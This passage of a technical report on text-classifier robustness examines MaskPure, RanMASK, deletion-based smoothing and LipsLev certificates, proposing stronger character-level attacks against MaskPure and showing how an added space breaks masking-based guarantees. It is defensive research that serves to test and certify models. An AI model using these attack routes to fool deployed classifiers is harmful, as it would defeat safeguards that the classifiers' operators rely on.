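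DiffPure and MaskPure have the same basic design, and both were first tested with attacks that handled the randomness imperfectly, so there is good reason to expect MaskPure's figures to fall under a better attack. DiffPure's drop can't be used to estimate the size of MaskPure's, because an image attacker can adjust every pixel slightly, while each typo is a whole visible edit. DiffPure still got nearly half of its answers right after its drop, so a large drop wouldn't mean that purification is useless.

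In one respect, MaskPure may be easier to attack than DiffPure. *Obfuscated Gradients* describes a shortcut for attacking defences that change their input only slightly. The attacker runs the purifier as usual but computes gradients as if it had left the input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that this works well against blurring and JPEG compression, which leave most of the image intact, but much less well against diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images considerably.

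MaskPure leaves at least 70% of the words in each copy unchanged, so it resembles the simple filters more closely. An attacker could rank the words and choose the typos using the classifier alone, which returns scores without noise, and query MaskPure only to check whether the altered text fools it. The classifier used in the AG News test is publicly available from TextAttack.

### The missing experiment

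None of these studies tested MaskPure with a character-level attack that averages its queries or uses only labels. Such a test could keep Gietz and Kalita's settings and their 1,000 AG News texts, and run four attacks on each voting rule:

- ordinary DeepWordBug, restarted with new random typos until it has used its queries
- DeepWordBug with 25 queries averaged at every step
- a label-only attack that starts from a heavily misspelt text and corrects it word by word
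- an attack that chooses typos on the bare classifier and checks them on MaskPure

All four should have the same limits on edits and queries, so that a larger budget doesn't make averaging look more effective. DeepWordBug makes about 200 queries for a 40-word news item, so repeating each one 25 times would take about 5,000. With 22 passes per query, this would take about two minutes per text on an A100, or a little over a day for all 1,000 texts. The tester should then submit each final text another 100 times and count the attack as a success only if most of the answers are wrong.

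*Obfuscated Gradients* suggests removing the limit on edits as an easy check on the attacks themselves. An attacker who may change everything should be able to fool any classifier. If MaskPure still appeared to resist, the problem would be in the attack's search.

If accuracy stayed near 80% under all four attacks, changing the context around a typo would probably account for most of MaskPure's benefit. A fall towards the 37.1% of undefended BERT would mean that MaskPure had worked mainly by disrupting DeepWordBug. Only a proof could rule out a stronger attack, even if accuracy stayed near 80%.

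## What can be proved about robustness to character edits?

A defender needs a certificate to rule out attacks that nobody has tried yet. A certificate is a proof or a statistical guarantee that no change up to a stated size, called the certified radius, alters the prediction. The word codes of Jones and colleagues came with such a guarantee, but it covered only one inner typo per word. Newer certificates cover any change that is small enough, which in practice means a few words, or one or two characters.

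### Turning a vote into a guarantee

Most certificates for large text classifiers rely on randomised smoothing, which researchers first developed for images. A smoothed classifier outputs the class that the base classifier would choose most often across all possible random changes to the input. RanMASK, the defence by Zeng and colleagues, uses masking as the random change. For a text *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the share of all possible masked copies that the base classifier assigns to the correct class. If *p*(*x*) is above one half, the smoothed classifier is right.

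Now suppose that an attacker changes *d* words and leaves the number of words as it was, which gives the text *x*′. Some masks hide every changed word. Under those masks, the copies of *x* and *x*′ are identical, so the classifier gives both the same label. The attacker can only gain votes from masks that leave at least one changed word visible. Zeng and colleagues write this as

*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*′) ≤ β × Δ.

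Here Δ is the chance that at least one changed word stays visible. β is the share of copies of the original text that the classifier gets right under those same masks, because the attacker can't take away votes that the correct class never had. If *k* of the *h* words stay visible, then

Δ = 1 − C(*h* − *d*, *k*) / C(*h*, *k*).

As long as *p*(*x*) − βΔ is above 0.5, the correct class keeps its majority whatever the attacker writes in those *d* places.

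Gietz and Kalita extend the proof to MaskPure, which refills the masks before classification. They add one assumption, that the language model always refills the same masked copy in the same way, so copies that are identical before refilling are also identical after it.

Take a 40-word news item with 80% of the words masked, so that 8 stay visible. If the attacker changes one word, it is visible in 8/40 = 20% of the copies. For two changed words,

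Δ = 1 − (32 × 31) / (40 × 39) = 0.364.

Suppose the classifier gets 95% of the copies of the original right and β has its worst possible value, 1. After a change to any two words, the correct class still has at least 0.95 − 0.364 = 0.586 of the votes. With three changed words, Δ is 0.498 and the guaranteed share falls to 0.452, which is less than a majority, so the certified radius is 2.

This text has about 77 million possible masked copies, too many to classify. Zeng and colleagues classify 5,000 random ones and compute a lower limit for *p*(*x*) that holds with 95% confidence. If the classifier labels 4,750 of them correctly, the limit is about 0.945. The guarantee is therefore statistical, with a small chance of being wrong for each text.

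The guarantee is the same whatever the attacker writes in place of a word. A synonym, a typo and a word filled with invisible characters each count as one changed word, so the defender doesn't need a list of likely replacements.

### How much masking a guarantee needs

Whatever the value of β, the formula can give a guarantee only if 1 − Δ is above 0.5, which matters for MaskPure. The product βΔ is the share of all copies that show a changed word and that the classifier gets right. Subtracting it from *p*(*x*) leaves the share of copies that hide every changed word and that the classifier gets right. This can't exceed 1 − Δ, the share of all copies that hide every changed word.

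For one changed word, 1 − Δ is simply the masking rate. At 30% masking, 70% of the copies show the changed word, and if the attacker turns all of them, they outvote the rest. So no guarantee is possible at a masking rate of 50% or below. (Rounding can lift the actual rate slightly above 50% in a text with an odd number of words.)

The table gives the share of copies that hide every changed word in a 40-word text. A guarantee is possible only where the figure is in bold.

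| Changed words | 30% masked | 50% masked | 70% masked | 80% masked | 90% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | **0.70** | **0.80** | **0.90** |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.48 | **0.64** | **0.81** |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.33 | **0.502** | **0.72** |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.31 | **0.57** |

Heavy masking often hides the one word that decides the class of a short review. On SST-2, Zeng and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 92.4% with 30% of the words masked to 81.4% with 80% masked, and they could not train a usable classifier at 90%. A better proof would not fix this, because if an attacker may replace the deciding word with any other, the true class of the text may change too, and the classifier's answer should not be guaranteed to stay the same.

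### The radii in MaskPure's table

Gietz and Kalita list MaskPure's median radius on AG News at six masking rates. The median radius is the largest number of changed words for which the guarantee covers at least half the texts. Four of the rates are 50% or lower, which should make the median radius 0, but Gietz and Kalita list it as 1 at those rates.

The comparison below is this report's own analysis. Its last column gives the highest radius the formula allows for a 40-word text, even if the classifier gets practically every copy right.

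| Masking rate | MaskPure, as listed | RanMASK, as first listed | RanMASK, rerun | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| 30% | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 70% | 2 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 80% | – | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | – | 5 | 4 | 6 |

All six of MaskPure's radii are one above the highest possible value. The likely cause is a counting error in the procedure that Zeng and colleagues published for RanMASK. They correctly define the radius as the largest *d* they can certify, but their program tries *d* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and returns the first value that fails the test instead of the last one that passes. A correctly classified text with no guarantee passes at 0 and fails at 1, so it gets a radius of 1. Gietz and Kalita write that they followed a similar process, so they may have repeated the error.

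The rerun supports this explanation. When Huang and colleagues trained and certified RanMASK themselves, they found median radii of 2, 4 and 4 at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, compared with 3, 5 and 5 in the original table. Differences in training could also lower a radius, but are unlikely to lower all three by exactly one.

The listed radius rises with the stated masking rate, which counts against another possible explanation, a mix-up between hidden and visible words. Gietz and Kalita's description of the algorithm is ambiguous about which words are hidden, but a mix-up would make the radius fall as the rate rose. Running MaskPure's public code would settle the question.

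If the analysis is right, MaskPure's median radius is 0 up to 50% masking and 1 at 60% and 70%. Gietz and Kalita ran their attack tests at 30% masking, where the theorem still holds but guarantees nothing, so it does not certify MaskPure's 87.8% accuracy under DeepWordBug.

Gietz and Kalita also argue that MaskPure is more efficient than RanMASK because it does about as well at 10% masking as RanMASK does at 40%. However, the certified radius would really be 0 in both cases. The two methods have the same listed radii at the four masking rates that both tables include, so the tables give no evidence that refilling strengthens the guarantee.

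RanMASK shows the same split between certified and measured robustness. Gietz and Kalita quote 77.1% accuracy for it under DeepWordBug, a figure that, according to Zeng and colleagues' preprint, comes from a version that masks only 5% of the words. That version can't certify anything. The version that masks 90% can, but its accuracy in the same comparison was 51.8%. When the 5% version returned average scores instead of vote counts, its accuracy fell to 23.4%, close to the 16.6% of undefended BERT. Most of its apparent robustness therefore came from the vote hiding information from the attacker.

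### Two gaps between the theorem and its use

The proof needs the true value of β, but Zeng and colleagues replaced it with *p*(*x*), and Gietz and Kalita did the same. To justify this, Zeng and colleagues chose the positions of the changed words at random and found that β and *p*(*x*) were almost equal on average. But an attacker doesn't choose at random, and β is higher for the most informative word than for an average one, because the classifier is more likely to be right when its input includes that word.

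The difference matters in an invented case where a 40-word review depends mainly on "awful" and the defence masks 60% of the words. The classifier is right on every copy that shows "awful" and on 80% of the others, so *p*(*x*) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. If "awful" is the changed word, Δ is 0.4.

- With 0.88 in place of β, the correct class seems to keep at least 0.88 − 0.88 × 0.4 = 0.528 of the votes, and the program certifies the review.
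- With the true β of 1, the correct class is sure of only 0.88 − 0.4 = 0.48, so the review should have no certificate.

Some of the published RanMASK radii may therefore be too high even after the correction for counting. Setting β to 1 for every text, as in the image method on which RanMASK builds, would avoid the problem. In this example, *p*(*x*) would then have to exceed 0.90 instead of 0.83.

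The other gap is that the theorem is about the most common label over all possible masks, but MaskPure votes on only 11 random copies. Suppose an attack within the certified radius leaves the correct class with 55% of all possible votes in a two-class task. The smoothed classifier is still right, but a majority vote of 11 random copies is wrong about 37% of the time. A defender who wants to rely on the guarantee needs many more copies. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 for each prediction when they measured their certificates.

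### How an added space breaks the proof

The proof depends on one step: hide the changed words, and the two texts look the same. That step fails if the attacker splits a word. Suppose that "cold" becomes "co ld" in the soup review and the defence hides both halves, with a blank for each mask:

- Original: The soup was \_\_\_ and awful
- Altered: The soup was \_\_\_ \_\_\_ and awful

The classifier receives an extra mask and may output a different label. The Hamming distance is undefined here because the two texts differ in length.

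If the attacker also removes a space elsewhere, the text has six words again, as in "The soup was co ld andawful". The guarantee then applies in principle, but just two character edits have changed the words at three of the six positions. In a long article, a split near the start and a join near the end would change the words at almost every position.

A Hamming guarantee covers any typo that stays inside a word, but not the spaces that an attack such as Charmer can add. Huang and colleagues make the same objection about inserted words, because adding even one takes the text outside the guarantee. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies randomised masking to models that rank search results, also assumes an attacker who alters a relatively small number of words.

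### Deleting words instead of masking them

Random deletion avoids this problem because it leaves no marker. If the defence deletes "cold" from the original review and both "co" and "ld" from the altered one, the remaining texts are identical. The idea comes from RS-Del, a 2023 two-class defence for malware detectors. Huang and colleagues extended it to text and to any number of classes in CERT-ED.

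The defence deletes each word independently with probability *q*, and the classifier labels what is left. As with masking, this is repeated for many copies, and the most common label becomes the prediction. If an attacker has replaced *r* words, all of them are deleted from a copy with probability *q*<sup>*r*</sup>. The attacker can therefore lower the winning class's share of the votes by at most 1 − *q*<sup>*r*</sup> and raise the runner-up's share by at most the same amount. The prediction cannot change if the winner's lead is larger than 2(1 − *q*<sup>*r*</sup>).

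Let *a* be a lower limit on the winner's share and *b* an upper limit on the runner-up's. Solving for *r* and rounding down gives the certified radius:

*r* = ⌊log<sub>*q*</sub>((2 + *b* − *a*) / 2)⌋.

With shares of 0.95 and 0.05 and 80% deletion, the fraction is (2 + 0.05 − 0.95) / 2 = 0.55. The logarithm of 0.55 to base 0.8 is 2.68, which rounds down to a radius of 2. As a check, two replaced words are both deleted with probability 0.64, so the attacker can reduce the lead of 0.90 by at most 2 × 0.36 = 0.72. Replacing three words could reduce it by up to 0.976, which is more than the lead.

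Inserted and deleted words also count towards the radius, and the proof shows that no mixture of edits is worse than the same number of replacements. If the attacker could only insert words, the same two shares would give a radius of 10.

Huang and colleagues measured the median radius on five datasets with RoBERTa as the classifier. The table shows one deletion rate for each.

| Dataset (average length in words) | Deletion rate | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it | Median radius |
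|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topics (38) | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB, film reviews (231) | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin, spam (228) | 95% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 10 |
| LUN, unreliable news (270) | 95% | 99.2% | 96.1% | 10 |
| SatNews, satirical news (385) | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

For spam, the classifier uses about one word in twenty, loses almost no accuracy, and still has a guarantee against any ten word edits for half of the messages. The results are much worse for film reviews, which are about as long, probably because the sentiment of a review can depend on a few words, while signs of spam appear throughout a message.

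Deletion has the same lower limit as masking. With 50% of the words deleted, the median radius was 0 on all five datasets. Deleting 99% raised the radius for spam to 25 but cut accuracy to 84.2%, and on AG News the classifier did no better than guessing.

On short texts, deletion has no clear advantage in radius. At a rate of 90%, the median on AG News was 3 with deletion and 4 with masking. However, only deletion's radius covers added and removed words, so Huang and colleagues compared the methods by counting the texts inside each guarantee. At a rate of 80% on AG News, where both methods have a median radius of 2, deletion covers at least 2.5 times as many texts. They also calculated that Text-CRS, an older method that claims to certify inserted and deleted words, has a radius of 0 under this definition for any text of more than two words.

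The main limitation for character-level attacks is that Huang and colleagues counted edits in whole words, separated by spaces. A typo inside a word counts as one replacement, however many letters it changes. Splitting a word counts as two edits (one replacement and one insertion), as does joining two words. A radius of 2 therefore protects a news item against two misspelt words or one added space, but not both. DeepWordBug typically makes a dozen or so edits to a news item, far more than this radius covers.

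Huang and colleagues point out that the same proof works if the defence deletes single characters and counts edits in characters. They did not test this, and it would probably reduce accuracy a great deal, because a radius of even one edit requires deleting more than half of the characters. With 60% deleted, the soup review might become "eou a olnaf". A classifier might learn to classify a long article from such fragments, but it could hardly recover the sentiment of a short review.

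### Bounding the effect of one character

A certificate can also come from the arithmetic inside the network, without random copies or sampling error. The earlier method of this kind is interval bound propagation, which Po-Sen Huang and colleagues applied to character and word replacements in 2019. It tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take under any permitted edit. For example, if a unit computes 3*u* − 2*v*, where *u* lies between 1 and 2 and *v* between 0 and 1, the result must lie between 3 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 2 − 2 × 0 = 6. The program passes these intervals from layer to layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest for every other class, no permitted edit can change the prediction.

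The intervals become too wide if the attacker may change any character. Each position could then hold any character, and intervals cannot encode the limit of one changed position, so they cover every text of that length. The 2019 method avoids this by running every one-edit variant through the first layers and computing the intervals afterwards. This was practical because the attacker could only replace a character with its neighbours on the keyboard, which gave at most 722 variants of an AG News text. Allowing all insertions, deletions and replacements raises the maximum to 85,686.

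Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) introduced a faster method, LipsLev, in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. It uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Here the unit is one character edit, and the output is the margin, the correct class's score minus another class's score. If each edit can reduce the margin by at most *G*, the certified radius is the margin divided by *G*, rounded down. With a margin of 2.6 and a *G* of 1, the radius is 2, so changing the prediction would take at least three edits.

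LipsLev works for a simple convolutional network that reads characters. The limit *G* is the product of one factor for each stage:

1. The network turns each character into a vector. An inserted or deleted character adds or removes a vector, and a replaced one moves from one vector to another. The factor is the largest such change for any character or pair of characters.
2. A convolutional layer slides a window of five or ten characters along the text and computes new vectors. One character appears in several windows, so the factor adds up its possible effect at each place in the window.
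3. The network adds up the results and computes a score for each class. The factor is the difference between the weights for the two classes.

After ordinary training, *G* is far too large to be useful. On SST-2, one such network had an accuracy of 87.2% and a *G* of 129, and LipsLev certified none of the sentences. The researchers therefore divide each stage by its own factor during training, which keeps *G* at 1 or below. With this restriction, accuracy fell to 66.6%, and LipsLev certified 7.2% of the sentences.

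Results were better on AG News, where the network classified 74.8% of the items correctly with no attack. The next table shows the share of items that are classified correctly and stay so after one or two character edits, according to each method. Charmer's figures are upper limits because they count the texts it failed to break, while the last three rows are proven.

| Method | One edit | Two edits | Time per text |
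|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer (an attack) | 62.2% | 46.5% | 7 seconds |
| Trying every possible edit | 62.1% | too slow | 29 seconds |
| Interval bounds | 29.1% | not possible | 32 seconds |
| LipsLev | 38.8% | 13.9% | 0.01 seconds |

Trying every possible single edit shows that 62.1% of the texts are robust to one edit. LipsLev is cautious and certifies only 38.8%. For two edits, the share of robust texts is between 13.9% and 46.5%. The exhaustive check also shows that Charmer missed almost none of the texts that one edit could break, at least on this small network.

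Interval bounds sometimes certify more texts than LipsLev. With another version of the network, they certified 61.5% of film reviews at one edit, while LipsLev certified only 31.4%. But interval bounds take longer than trying every edit, so they have no practical use in this setting. LipsLev's advantages are its speed and its ability to certify robustness to more than one edit. Its best results were on long fake-news articles, where it certified 91.3% at one edit and 75.3% at two, although that test had only 50 articles. On SST-2, it never certified more than 1.8% of the sentences at two edits.

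A defender can check robustness to a single edit without any of this theory, by running every variant of a text through the classifier. A 240-character news item has at most about 40,000 one-edit variants, few enough to test on BERT or any other deterministic classifier. Two edits allow up to about 1.6 billion variants, so a defender needs a bound such as LipsLev's. A randomised defence is harder to check even for one edit, because the classifier must run on many randomised copies of each variant.

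LipsLev does not yet work for BERT or other transformers. The researchers list three main obstacles. A tokenizer can turn one changed character into several changed tokens, as when "boston" becomes "bosfon", and the method cannot bound the size of that change. Without a tokenizer, transformers must read text character by character, and they are known to classify film reviews poorly that way. The standard transformer also has no finite Lipschitz constant, so there is no fixed limit on how much a small change in its input can alter its output. For now, classifiers with a proven guarantee measured in character edits are about 20 points less accurate on AG News than the ones people use.
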